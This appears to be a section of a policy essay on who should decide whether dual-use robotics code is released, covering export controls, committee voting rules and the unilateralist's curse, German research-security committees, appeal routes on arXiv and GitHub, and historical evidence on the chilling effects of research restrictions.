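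Both models were closed, so people could use them through a service but could not download the weights. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that anyone could download. Commerce's letters depend on its authority over items subject to the EAR, so a similar letter could cover a robot program that a laboratory had withheld or strictly gated but, under the current wording, not one that it had published. A volunteer project with a strict gate would also be no better able than Anthropic to check nationality.

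American policy has so far not restricted published weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the export of some weights, but Just Security notes that it explicitly targeted only closed models. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026 through BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), whose new restrictions concern chips and access to computing power. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the government's voluntary safety review of frontier models also exempts open-weight models from American companies.

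Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. For robots, the obvious chokepoint would be hardware, although the Nvidia modules in Russian drones show how badly hardware controls can fail.

China could stop its companies from releasing model weights but has not done so. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing is promoting open models while stressing security, and has not settled how to balance the two. Revelli, in *Every connected robot is a dual-use device*, writes that Beijing is weighing export controls on weights. If it adopts them, Western roboticists could lose access to future versions of models like Qwen, which Nvidia used as the base for its Cosmos model for robots.

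### Rules on buying robots

Most of the American government's recent action on robots concerns who makes them. Revelli, whose company sells garden robots and would gain from limits on Chinese rivals, describes a series of measures that began with the Chinese drone maker DJI, which the Federal Communications Commission put on a list of equipment it considers a security risk. The Pentagon's list of companies it links to China's military now includes RoboSense and Hesai, which make laser sensors for robots, and Revelli says the robot maker Unitree was added later. He also cites the American Security Robotics Act and the GUARD Act.

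These measures address spying, remote control and dependence on Chinese suppliers. They can restrict what an agency or a federally funded laboratory buys, and they may make some machines harder to sell in the United States. None of them appears to restrict the publication of robotics code. A university that can't spend federal money on a Unitree robot can still post software for training one to walk, and anyone in China can download it.

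## Who sits on the deciding body, how it votes and how to appeal

Export law does not restrict most open robotics code, so each laboratory normally decides for itself whether to publish. When several laboratories have reached the same result, any one of them can publish it, even if the others object. A shared committee could prevent that, but it would also make mistakes, and the number would depend largely on its voting rule.

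### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a discovery. They all want what is best for everyone, but each estimates imperfectly whether the step would do good. If it would do harm, most of them will probably see that. But the step happens if even one person misjudges it, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

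Bostrom and colleagues use the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong.

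A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose ten laboratories have each written the same swarming package, and releasing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory has a 10 percent chance of wrongly favouring release, and they make their mistakes independently. A single laboratory then holds back with probability 0.9. Independent probabilities multiply, so all ten hold back with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. In the other 65 percent of cases, at least one laboratory publishes. For *n* laboratories that each err with probability *p*,

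chance of release = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The formula applies even if no one is selfish. But a group that also wants credit for publishing first may well convince itself to release more often. If that doubles the error rate to 20 percent, the chance that at least one of the ten publishes rises to 89 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues describe a correction that a laboratory can make without consulting anyone. The winner of an auction has often overestimated the prize, so careful bidders offer less than they think it is worth. Similarly, a laboratory can ask what it should believe about the value of a release if its own decision were the one that mattered, since that would mean all the others had held back. In the paper's worked example, a release with a value of zero is neutral, and the true value and the error in each estimate both typically differ from zero by about 1. If only one laboratory has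 the result, it should release whenever its estimate is above zero. If two have it, each should release only if its estimate is above 0.54, and if four have it, only if its estimate is above 1.

Robotics groups would find this hard to apply because they rarely know how many others have the same result, and they can't control what less cautious groups do. Even if Swift's developers kept their own code private, they couldn't stop Delft or anyone else from publishing.

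### Vetoes and majorities

A committee whose members can each block a release has the opposite problem. If ten reviewers consider a harmless package and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, the chance that at least one vetoes it is again 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and mention the vetoes of the UN Security Council's permanent members.

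Requiring six of the ten votes makes mistakes much rarer, because six people have to be wrong at once. The chance of that is the sum, for *k* from 6 to 10, of

C(10, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* reviewers out of ten. It comes to about 0.015 percent.

| Rule for ten people, each wrong 10% of the time | Dangerous work released | Harmless work blocked |
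|---|---|---|
| Anyone can release | 65% | Almost never |
| Anyone can veto | Almost never | 65% |
| Release needs six votes | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| Restriction needs six votes | 0.16% | 0.015% |

The last two rows differ because of ties. If release needs six votes, a five–five split blocks it, so five mistaken reviewers can block a harmless package. A committee of eleven can't tie if everyone votes, and its simple majority errs about 0.03 percent of the time in either direction.

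Two rules with equal error rates can do different amounts of harm. Suppose one result in a thousand is dangerous. If any of ten people can release a result, nearly all 999 harmless ones come out, and the dangerous one has a 65 percent chance of coming out too. If any of the ten can veto, the dangerous result stays private, but so do about 650 harmless ones. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* disputes the paper, arguing that acting alone usually does more good than harm. That is plausible with numbers like these, unless the one dangerous result would do more harm than 650 others would do good.

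All these figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, but real reviewers don't. Suppose each reviewer still errs 10 percent of the time, but half of those errors come from a blind spot they all share, perhaps because they trust the same misleading demonstration. Then the whole committee is wrong 5 percent of the time, and because no majority can correct a shared error, the error rate under the six-vote rule rises from 0.015 percent to about 5 percent. The curse also becomes milder. The chance that at least one of ten laboratories releases the dangerous package falls from 65 to about 45 percent, because laboratories that share their mistakes act more like a single laboratory.

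An error rate of 10 percent may also be optimistic. When the American biosecurity board reversed its advice on the H5N1 papers, a third of the voters opposed publishing one of them, so at least a third were wrong, whichever side was right. Ten independent reviewers who each err a third of the time would get a six-vote decision wrong about 8 percent of the time, which is still far below 65 percent but not negligible. A committee can preserve some independence by having members write down their judgements before discussing a case.

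### The proposed role for the professional societies

Righetti and Boulanin want RAS and euRobotics to draw up the risk categories, but someone would also have to apply them to particular papers and repositories. A society can write the categories once, in public, with comments from anyone interested. Ruling on individual works calls for different people, who have time to read code, access to restricted material, and no stake in the outcome.

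Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, ask the same questions about AI, including who should take part in release decisions and who should manage and pay for the process. They point out that specialist organisations in biology already classify microbes by risk, and that information-sharing centres in computer security handle the disclosure of software flaws. Robotics has societies that could do similar work, but RAS's board members have shown more interest in education than in adjudication, and euRobotics is promoting defence robotics.

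### Germany's committees

Germany has a two-level system that covers every field of research. In 2014, the German Research Foundation (DFG), which funds much of the country's university research, and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, set up a Joint Committee on security-relevant research. It advises the two organisations, publishes guidance and helps universities establish local ethics committees, which consider individual projects.

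*Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024), the Joint Committee's fifth report, describes both levels. The Joint Committee normally has 12 researchers, at least one of whom must cover ethics or law. The DFG and the Leopoldina jointly appoint them for three years. The committee usually meets twice a year, and the Leopoldina reports that the committee's mandate now runs until 2030.

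The 11 members in October 2024 included specialists in virology, chemistry, law, medical ethics and peace research. The member whose field was closest to robotics was Ulrike von Luxburg, who works on machine learning theory. The report lists nobody from an engineering department, although six of the 15 recent local cases whose subject is known were in engineering.

At least 122 local committees or similar bodies advise more than 300 institutions, and their structures vary widely. Fifteen Bavarian universities and a competence centre share one committee, which would suit small robotics groups that couldn't staff their own. Mannheim's ordinary ethics committee brings in two extra experts for security cases. About a third of the institutions rely on a commissioner, usually one person who looks into cases on request and can ask others for help. This needs fewer people than a committee but lacks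 the protection of a majority vote. The German Aerospace Center, which has a large robotics institute, was still discussing whether to set up a committee when it last updated its entry in the report's list in November 2022.

The local committees can only advise. Researchers are supposed to consult them before starting a project with significant security risks, and then decide for themselves. But a negative opinion could lead to a group being denied a grant. The DFG asks applicants for a statement on risks and benefits if a project could directly produce something that could be misused to cause serious harm, and applicants should attach the local committee's opinion if their university's rules require one.

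Negative opinions are rare. In four surveys covering 2016 to 2023, the committees reported at least 124 cases and advised outright against nine, or about 7 percent. The true number of cases is higher because many committees didn't answer. Contact people at institutions with 59 of the 122 committees answered the latest survey, and only 11 committees reported any cases for 2022 and 2023. Those 11 considered 30 projects. They approved at least seven without conditions and 11 with conditions, and advised against two entirely. Decisions took between a week and three months.

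None of the case descriptions mentions a robot. In *Gemeinsamer Ausschuss zum Umgang mit sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung in Deutschland*, Lengauer (2022), who co-chairs the Joint Committee, lists industrial-robot research that might help someone build war drones, but as an example of dual use rather than a case. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert also illustrate dual use with several AI studies, including one that predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs and another that used drug-discovery software to find toxic molecules. The two computer-science cases in the latest survey may have involved AI, but the report doesn't show whether they did.

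The engineering and technology cases are more informative. One local committee partly advised against simulation software for fluid mechanics and semiconductors because the project involved a US and Chinese company with close military ties. Another sent an engineering project with a clear dual-use purpose to the institution's board and a federal ministry because the funder's conditions made it look like contract research. Of the two wholly negative opinions, one rejected an energy project because the committee considered it an arms collaboration, and the other was based on the involvement of Chinese partners known to work with China's military.

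In all four cases the committee judged the people involved at least as much as the technology. That is understandable, because the danger of a program depends heavily on its user, and a committee can find out who a project's partners are. It does not know who will download an open repository, so the German experience is a better guide to judging collaborations than public releases.

The Joint Committee's guiding questions would still be useful in robotics. Local committees ask whether the same risks could already arise from published work (the marginal-risk test), what harm could follow from not doing the research, and whether to reassess the project later, when its risks are easier to judge. The Joint Committee declines to set red lines and leaves each case to the local committees.

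Because of that flexibility, two universities can reach different conclusions about the same project, and a researcher may not know in advance what either will decide. Many researchers don't know that the committees exist. The contact people put their committee's visibility within the institution at less than 50 percent on average. Members have other jobs and rarely have administrative staff. An institution can also lose its expertise when the vice-president who chaired the committee leaves office.

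### Conflicts of interest

Suppose an employee of a drone company sits on a robotics committee that is considering whether to restrict an open autopilot. The company gains from a restriction if it sells a competing product, and from openness if it builds its drones on the autopilot. But the employee may be the only member who understands the code well, so excluding industry would make the committee less competent. Requiring members to declare such interests, and letting those who have them answer questions but not vote, would keep most of the benefit of their expertise.

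Companies and laboratories can also gain from withholding their own work. Whittlestone and Ovadya want decisions to go through established processes so that laboratories can't cite misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. They also warn that less openness could give a few wealthy groups and nations disproportionate control. A committee can't force an author to publish, but it could refuse to confirm that safety was the reason for withholding code. A conference such as RSS could then require that confirmation before excusing authors from a promise to release code.

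Military funding creates a less obvious conflict of interest. A member whose laboratory depends on defence grants might oppose an "unacceptable" category that included the funder's projects. The same member might favour restricting similar work elsewhere because the funder wants to keep its lead. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert expect German committees to face more such questions as the EU considers removing the boundary between civilian and defence research.

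Members' nationality matters too, even when none of them has a financial interest. The German committees have good reasons to worry about partners linked to China's army, but a Chinese committee could raise the same objection to a partner linked to NATO. Righetti and Boulanin name a US-based society with members around the world and a European one. A committee drawn mostly from allied countries would probably share assumptions about whose military use was harmful, and requiring a larger majority wouldn't correct them.

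Laboratories that had no part in choosing a committee also have little reason to obey it. If six of the ten laboratories with the swarming package accept a committee's decision to withhold it, four could still release it. If each of those four independently has a 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. Letting these four help choose the committee would reduce that risk, even if their representatives made agreement harder to reach.

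### Where an author can appeal

Existing appeal routes were designed for disputes over spam, poor scholarship, abuse and trade law. Today, an author whose robotics work was restricted for safety reasons would have to use one of them.

| Who made the decision | Who hears the appeal | Are reasons given? | Deadline for appealing | How often decisions change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Appellate moderators | No detailed reasons | None stated | No known rate |
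| GitHub | GitHub staff | Yes, whenever possible | Six months | Headline figures give no success rate |
| Hugging Face | The model's owner for refused access, the company for removals | Often none for refused access; EU law requires them for removals | Rejected applicants can't reapply; at least six months for removals under EU law | No known rate |
| A robotics conference | Normally the programme chairs, if anyone | Usually, in the reviews | Depends on the conference | No known rate |
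| US Commerce Department | An under secretary in the same department | Yes, as far as national security allows | 45 days | No known rate |

arXiv's help page *Appealing a moderation decision* requires authors to explain why the moderators should reconsider and to describe the research in detail. Most appeals take up to two weeks. If the appellate moderators say no, the author can't appeal again. In unusual cases the author can write to the chair of the section's editorial committee, who will review the procedure but is very unlikely to overrule a moderator about a paper's content. An author whom arXiv refused on safety grounds would have to guess which part of the paper had caused the trouble.

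According to GitHub's *Appeal and Reinstatement*, users can ask for reinstatement if they are willing to fix the problem, or appeal if they think they broke no rule. The maintainers of a swarming package could remove its target-assignment module and seek reinstatement, or keep it and argue on appeal that GitHub permits it. They could also argue that the penalty was too severe and that a login requirement would be enough. A person must decide every appeal. If the original reviewer handles the appeal and wants to refuse it, another staff member reviews it independently.

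GitHub's second reviewer could considerably reduce the number of harmless projects that stay restricted. If each reviewer wrongly condemns a harmless project 10 percent of the time, and they err independently, the chance that both do so is 1 percent. But people with dangerous projects can appeal too. If the first reviewer wrongly clears 10 percent of these projects and the second wrongly clears 10 percent of the remaining 90, the total rises to 19 percent. Each appeal gives an author another chance to find an optimistic reviewer, which is a small-scale version of the unilateralist's curse. This added risk is worth accepting when most restricted projects are harmless. For the few that could do severe harm, a panel that decides by majority would be safer than one fresh reviewer.

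The available figures don't show how well these appeals work. GitHub's *Transparency Center* has listed 30,371 disabled projects and 8,829 hidden accounts under the heading "Appeals and reinstatements", but these totals don't show how many appeals succeeded. GitHub is more open about government takedown requests. Its *2022 Transparency Report* (2023) explains that it posts the requests it processes in a public repository, so outsiders could see if a state asked it to remove a flight controller.

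Authors usually have their best chance of influencing a conference's decision before it is made, by replying to the reviewers if the conference allows it. Winning an appeal months later would help little because the programme would already have closed. Applicants for an American export licence can also respond before a refusal, normally within 20 days of the Commerce Department's notice that it intends to refuse. Any later appeal stays inside the department, and Congress has sharply limited what courts can review.

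### What the EU Digital Services Act guarantees

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online intermediaries, gives users some rights that platforms must respect. It covers companies based outside the EU if they offer services to people in the EU. GitHub and Hugging Face both store users' material and distribute it to the public, so their public repositories fall under the Act's rules for online platforms.

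When such a platform removes or restricts material as illegal or against its terms, it must normally tell the user which facts and rule it relied on and whether it used automated tools. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint. After that, the user can go to a certified dispute-settlement body, although its decision doesn't bind the platform. Platforms must also publish how many complaints they received and how often they reversed their decisions. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or assets of no more than €10 million are exempt from the complaint rules but must still give reasons.

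arXiv's position is less clear. The Act covers services that someone normally provides for remuneration, and arXiv charges neither authors nor readers. That may not be decisive, because the European Commission has applied the Act's strictest rules to Wikipedia, which is also free and non-profit. Even if the Act covers arXiv, refusing to post a new paper may not count as restricting material that it already hosts. A conference's rejection and an export authority's refusal almost certainly fall outside the Act.

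The Act also does little for people who want access to a gated model. If Meta turns down a robotics student's request on Hugging Face, the decision is Meta's, and Hugging Face hasn't restricted anything the student uploaded. The Act doesn't give anyone a right to publish dual-use code either. If GitHub changed its terms to ban drone software, it would have to explain each removal and hear complaints, but the maintainers would probably lose unless they could show the ban didn't apply to them.

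### Giving reasons without describing the danger

A good explanation would tell the author exactly which part of the work is dangerous and why, but if made public, it could also serve as instructions. Bostrom and colleagues run into this problem when they recommend that people share their evidence before acting, because sharing that evidence may be what is in dispute. In one of the AI studies in the German report, for example, researchers used drug-discovery software to find toxic molecules. They wanted to warn others about misuse, but the warning could also have given someone the idea.

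Secrecy makes it hard for committees to learn from each other. In half of the 30 recent German cases, the contact people didn't name the field, and Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert think confidentiality is probably why so many gave few details. As a result, a researcher planning a drone project can't look up how a committee treated a similar one, and nobody can check whether two committees apply the same standard.

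A committee can avoid much of the difficulty by telling the author more than it tells the public. The author already knows what is in the work, so a private letter can usually be specific. For the swarming package, the committee might tell the author that the target-assignment module is the problem, that it would accept the rest, and that it will look again in a year. The public notice could give the risk category, the vote and the review date without naming the module.

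A private letter can still reveal too much if the committee has thought of a use that the author hasn't, or if the danger comes from combining the package with another group's unpublished work. The committee could then ask someone with access to the whole file to argue the author's side. In some British national-security cases, a "special advocate" sees secret evidence and challenges it on behalf of a person who may not see it. This is slow and expensive, and the advocate usually can't discuss the secret evidence with that person. In robotics it would make sense only for a handful of cases, and the author would still have to accept a decision without knowing the full reason.

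## Chilling effects on legitimate research

A chilling effect occurs when people drop, delay or hold back legitimate work because they fear a rule or its enforcement. For example, a laboratory that has had a paper refused without learning the full reason may avoid the subject next time, and no rejection letter or appeal would record that decision. Nobody seems to have measured chilling effects in robotics. The best evidence comes from mouse genetics, research on dangerous microbes, and patents that the American government kept secret during the Second World War.

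### Forbidden, delayed and avoided work

A restriction can forbid a project, as when a committee places a target-recognition program in the "unacceptable" tier. It can delay permitted work, for example by making a student wait six weeks for a licence. And it can make people avoid permitted projects because they aren't sure what the rule forbids.

Research that people avoid is much harder to measure than research that is forbidden or delayed. Forbidden projects are fairly easy to count if the committee keeps records, and dates and invoices document delays. Researchers who avoid a topic usually work on something else, so the total number of papers may not fall. Surveys tend to reach researchers who stayed in the field and miss those who left, who may have had several reasons for leaving, such as money or a better job.

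A small calculation shows how uncertainty can stop a harmless project. Suppose a researcher would lose *L* months of work if the rule turned out to cover the project, and thinks the chance of this is *q*. If the project is worth *B* months more than the next-best topic, it makes sense to start only if

*q* × *L* < *B*.

A vague rule could deter students without their supervisors noticing any problem. In an invented example, a doctoral student would lose 12 months if a committee blocked a thesis chapter on drone tracking, but values the chapter at one month more than a safer topic. If the real chance of a block is 2 percent, the expected loss is 0.24 months and the student should go ahead. If the rule is vague and the student guesses 15 percent, the expected loss is 1.8 months and the student would choose the safer topic. A supervisor with several other projects would lose only three months,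 and so would go ahead even at 15 percent.

### Easier access to engineered mice

The best-designed study looked at the reverse case, in which a restriction ended. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on Cre-lox and Onco, two technologies for engineering mice. Academics who wanted to use the mice faced strict conditions, including claims by DuPont on their later discoveries. At the end of the decade the US National Institutes of Health negotiated two agreements that replaced these conditions with a simple, free licence. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit, would supply the mice.

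*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) counted later citations to the article that first described each of 2,171 engineered or naturally mutated mice, because researchers who use a mouse routinely cite that article. The agreements covered 130 of the mice, and the other 2,041 served as a comparison group. The study compared the two groups before and after the agreements to separate the effect of easier access from the general growth of the field.

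After a two-year allowance for new work to appear, citations to the newly opened mice rose 30 percent more than they otherwise would have. The effect was 22 percent in the first three years after that and 43 percent later. Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations by senior authors who had not cited the mouse before rose by 38 percent, while those by earlier users rose by 13 percent, which could be due to chance. The number of new keywords in the citing articles rose by 26 percent, which suggests that researchers were using the mice to study new topics.

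In the published version of the study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) found no decline in the creation of new mice when access was free.

A gated robotics repository would resemble the mice before the agreements, since researchers would know the tool existed but some would find the terms too troublesome. If opening access raises use by 30 percent, closing it again would cut use by about 23 percent (1 − 1/1.3). The loss in robotics would probably be smaller, because DuPont wanted rights over other people's results, which deters researchers much more than a form asking for a name and a purpose. A roboticist can also often find a similar open program, whereas making an equivalent mouse takes a long time. Some of the increase may also have come from researchers switching from one mouse to another, which looks the same as additional research in citation data.

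### Security rules for dangerous microbes

After someone mailed anthrax spores to American addresses in 2001, killing five people, Congress tightened control over "select agents", a list of dangerous microbes and toxins. Laboratories that kept them had to register and accept inspections, and their staff had to pass federal security checks.

Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published the main study of the effects in 2010. They counted papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002 and compared the counts with research funding. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the list, as a control. The first two columns of figures below come from Morse's *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (2015), and the last two are calculated from them.

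| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper, after ÷ before | The same, divided by the control's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 | 1 |

Dias and colleagues reported a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select-agent research. But the cost per paper also rose by half for an unregulated bacterium, so the rules might explain an increase closer to 1.5 times for Ebola and 3.7 times for anthrax.

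Even those figures probably overstate the effect. Morse points out that the study didn't allow for changes in the kind of research, or for the rising cost of animals and high-containment laboratories. Funding had also grown sharply, and a new laboratory spends money for some time before it publishes anything. His criticisms are reasonable, although he had a stake in the matter. He worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps run the programme, and had co-chaired the committee that designed the original framework.

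Researchers in the field published more papers each year after the laws took effect, and new scientists joined them, although many didn't stay. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. Researchers told Dias and colleagues in interviews that they had kept their partnerships but that sending each other organisms, particularly abroad, had become slower and more tedious. Nearly all complained about paperwork. In a separate survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40 percent of select-agent researchers said they had used research money for required security upgrades, and over 20 percent said the rules affected their ability to collaborate.

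Most of this evidence concerns expense and delay. The evidence that people avoided the field altogether is largely anecdotal. A few prominent scientists announced that they would give up select-agent research, and some curators reportedly destroyed their microbe collections to avoid registering them. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes Tom Foral, a graduate student in Connecticut who kept anthrax samples he should have destroyed. He faced prison and large fines, and ended up with a record that could rule out a military career. A case like his, or like Roth's conviction under export law, could frighten many people who are never prosecuted, but nobody has counted them.

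Robotics code doesn't need a sealed laboratory, so a similar rule would not multiply the cost of a paper in the same way. But projects with strict access controls or an export licence, at least, would still face identity checks, record-keeping and slow exchanges with foreign partners.

### Inventors who moved to other fields

Between 1940 and 1945 the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret. Each order suspended the patent application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention. Inventors could not appeal, and they faced up to two years in prison if they disobeyed. The office lifted nearly all of the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

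*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) compared firms' patenting before and after the war. The larger the share of a firm's wartime patent applications in a technology that were made secret, the more likely the firm was to stop patenting in that technology. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms and those without government research contracts. Gross can't be sure whether these firms stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. He leans towards the first because small firms changed the most, even though large firms would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets.

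This is the best available evidence that a restriction can lead people to avoid permitted work. By 1946 almost nothing stopped these firms from returning to their old subjects. Perhaps changing direction twice was too expensive, or the firms expected new orders, since Congress made the secrecy power permanent in 1951.

The secrecy orders also affected other inventors. Because most of the orders ended together, an invention from 1940 had typically been secret for years and one from 1945 only for months. Gross compared both with similar inventions that had stayed public. Among firms without government contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. The difference came mainly from follow-up inventions three or four years later, and then faded. Long secrecy therefore seems to have prevented a generation of follow-up work without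 permanently suppressing the ideas. It also kept the ideas from spreading while the orders lasted, as intended, since new technical words from the secret patents spread through books and other patents only after the orders ended.

Nobody has proposed anything so severe for robotics, where an author whose paper is refused can still post it on a personal website. The firms also lost profits from their patents, which matter less to a university group. But a small laboratory that depends on grants and publications might well react as the small firms did and move to a subject where it can count on publishing.

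### Legal threats and export compliance

Security researchers test other people's products for flaws, often without permission. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes the American laws on fraud, hacking and copyright that can put them at legal risk. It also reports that many academics don't consider this risk, or assume that their university's ethics board has dealt with it. The laws don't deter these academics, though they may be in more danger than they realise.

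*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) describes a similar problem in AI, where companies can suspend the accounts of researchers who probe their models. A suspension also interrupts any other work that needs the same access, so many researchers wait to see what happens to the first people who try. Researchers also have an incentive to study less important risks, because the reaction to more serious findings is hard to predict. Neither paper reports how many researchers gave up.

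Someone who tests a commercial robot may face the same choice, and this testing is needed. Righetti and Boulanin cite a finding that a majority of ROS users admit they invest too little in securing their applications. Asking the manufacturer for consent would remove most of the legal risk but could let the manufacturer steer the research.

No comparable figures were found for export-control compliance in universities. Keith argued that, in American universities after 2001, some of the new security laws and policies replaced educators' judgement with that of law enforcement on core academic matters. This is an objection of principle and is little evidence of how much work was lost. Dias and colleagues did not establish whether export licences caused some of the delays with foreign partners. In robotics, the burden probably falls mainly on projects that withhold some material, because fully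 published code is generally exempt from export controls.

### How much code roboticists share

Any chilling effect in robotics would start from a low level of code sharing. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (Zhou, Brunke and colleagues, 2023) looked for links to open code in conference papers from 2016 to 2021. It found open code for almost 5 percent of ICRA papers in 2021, compared with more than 60 percent at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

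The true gap is probably smaller, because Zhou and colleagues searched the NeurIPS papers themselves and a separate index of code, but searched only the publisher's web page for each ICRA paper. They would have missed many links that appear only inside an ICRA paper. The figures are also five years old, and *Run to the Source*, in IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine, describes code repositories as a common addition to robotics articles.

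Zhou and colleagues include extra effort and the risk of releasing code with errors among the reasons for keeping code private, but they don't mention misuse. Much robotics code therefore stays private for reasons unrelated to misuse, and a new rule would affect only code that authors would otherwise have shared. But authors do respond to mild pressure. At NeurIPS, the share of papers with code rose by about 20 percentage points in 2019, when the organisers introduced a reproducibility checklist. A checklist about misuse might reduce sharing just as effectively.

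It is unclear whether the shared code helps other researchers. ICRA papers with code typically received more citations, but few papers had code, and strong groups may both share more code and attract more citations. Cervera (2018), in *Try to Start It! The Challenge of Reusing Code in Robotics Research*, examined the code released with 2017 ICRA papers and concluded that it is harder to reuse than it might seem. Results from AI are more encouraging. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) uses results from an earlier replication study, in which researchers reproduced 86 percent of findings with open code and data, against 33 percent with open data alone. Robotics laboratories might gain less from shared code because they would also need a similar robot.

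These low and uncertain figures would make a chilling effect hard to detect. Suppose authors publish 2,000 papers a year on drones, swarms and tracking, and 5 percent of them, or 100, come with code. If a new rule led a fifth of those authors to withhold their code, the count would fall to 80. But two yearly counts of this size typically differ by about 13 by chance (√(100 + 80)), so a fall of 20 would not be convincing evidence of a chilling effect.

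Sharing can also fall for other reasons. *Position* (2026) reports that the share of machine-learning papers with code has declined or stagnated, with no security rule to explain it. It puts the share at around half, while another study it cites found 20 percent at three large conferences in 2024. Measuring the effect of a robotics rule would require choosing one counting method before the rule began and comparing drone papers with papers on a harmless subject such as warehouse robots.

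No survey appears to have asked roboticists whether they have dropped a topic or withheld code because of dual-use rules. Surveys in neighbouring fields ask about opinions. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 58 percent of the machine-learning researchers who answered strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. *Thorny Roses* (2023), which surveyed language-technology professionals about misuse, cites an earlier poll in which 59 percent thought it unethical to build systems that are easy to misuse. A survey of roboticists would therefore have to ask why someone dropped a project, to distinguish researchers who gave up work such as target recognition out of conviction from those deterred by a rule.

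### Who bears the cost

Hugging Face's *Why I Believe Open Robotics Makes Us Safer, Not Less Safe* (2026) says that closed robotics disadvantages students, researchers and educators, as well as people such as agricultural engineers and occupational therapists. It gives no figures, and the company earns its money from open models, but the studies support the claim for some of these groups.

Restrictions are most likely to hurt students. In the mouse study, people who had not used a mouse before benefited most from easier access, and students are nearly always first-time users. They also have less time to recover from a blocked project and less standing to argue with a committee.

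Compliance is harder on small laboratories because much of the work doesn't shrink with the size of the group. A classification that takes one person a week takes up a third of a three-person laboratory's staff time that week, but only a fiftieth of a fifty-person institute's. The large institute may also have a lawyer to do it. The wartime patents fit this pattern, since small firms were the most likely to leave a field.

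The evidence on how restrictions affect researchers in sanctioned or poorer countries is mostly indirect. The decline in international anthrax research and the complaints about sending organisms abroad suggest that foreign partners are among the first affected. A group that can't afford more engineers may depend heavily on shared software, and would lose more than a rich one if access to that software were restricted. In the mouse study, citations from institutions new to a mouse rose by 27 percent, but that figure doesn't show which countries those institutions were in.

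Deterring security testers mostly harms people other than the testers. A researcher who decides not to examine a hospital robot can study something else, but the hospital keeps a robot whose flaws nobody has reported.

### Whether clear and narrow rules prevent a chill

Supporters of moderation can reply that most of these problems come from vague or sweeping rules. Righetti and Boulanin ask for clear rules that leave low-risk work alone. If authors could tell at once that a rule didn't apply to them, few would have reason to avoid a topic.

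The mouse study supports the point about clarity. After the agreements, DuPont's patents remained in force and researchers still needed a licence, but the terms became simple, free and the same for everyone. This was enough to bring in many new users. A standard form and a quick answer might likewise make access controls on robotics material tolerable.

However, clear rules did not remove the fear among microbe researchers. The researchers had an official list of regulated agents, and in one survey 93.4 percent agreed that the government should regulate these agents, but many also worried that accidentally breaking a rule would damage their careers. In the earlier formula, a clear list lowers *q*, the perceived chance of trouble, but does not reduce *L*, the loss if trouble comes.

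A rule that covers a small share of research overall can still cover a large share of one field. The wartime secrecy orders covered only about one in 25 patent applications, but at the height of the war they covered between a quarter and a third of those in computers and communications, the category that included radar. Firms then withdrew from whole areas of technology, including inventions that no order had covered. A robotics rule that affected 1 percent of all papers could likewise fall mostly on a few subjects, where most of the false alarms from screening would also occur.

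In the same study, Gross found no loss of later citations for inventions in thousands of other patent applications that officials examined and decided not to make secret. This is somewhat reassuring about screening. But the office sent letters to applicants when it issued an order, and those it cleared may never have known about the review, whereas a robotics author who waits three weeks for a committee's decision would certainly know about it.

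The select-agent list shows that a narrow class can stay narrow, at least in one respect. In 1997 it had 42 entries, all dangerous to people. By 2015 it had 65, but 21 of those threatened only animals or plants, so the number dangerous to people had grown by just two. The list grew mainly because the government extended the rules to agriculture. The equivalent in robotics would be extending a rule written for armed drones to walking robots.

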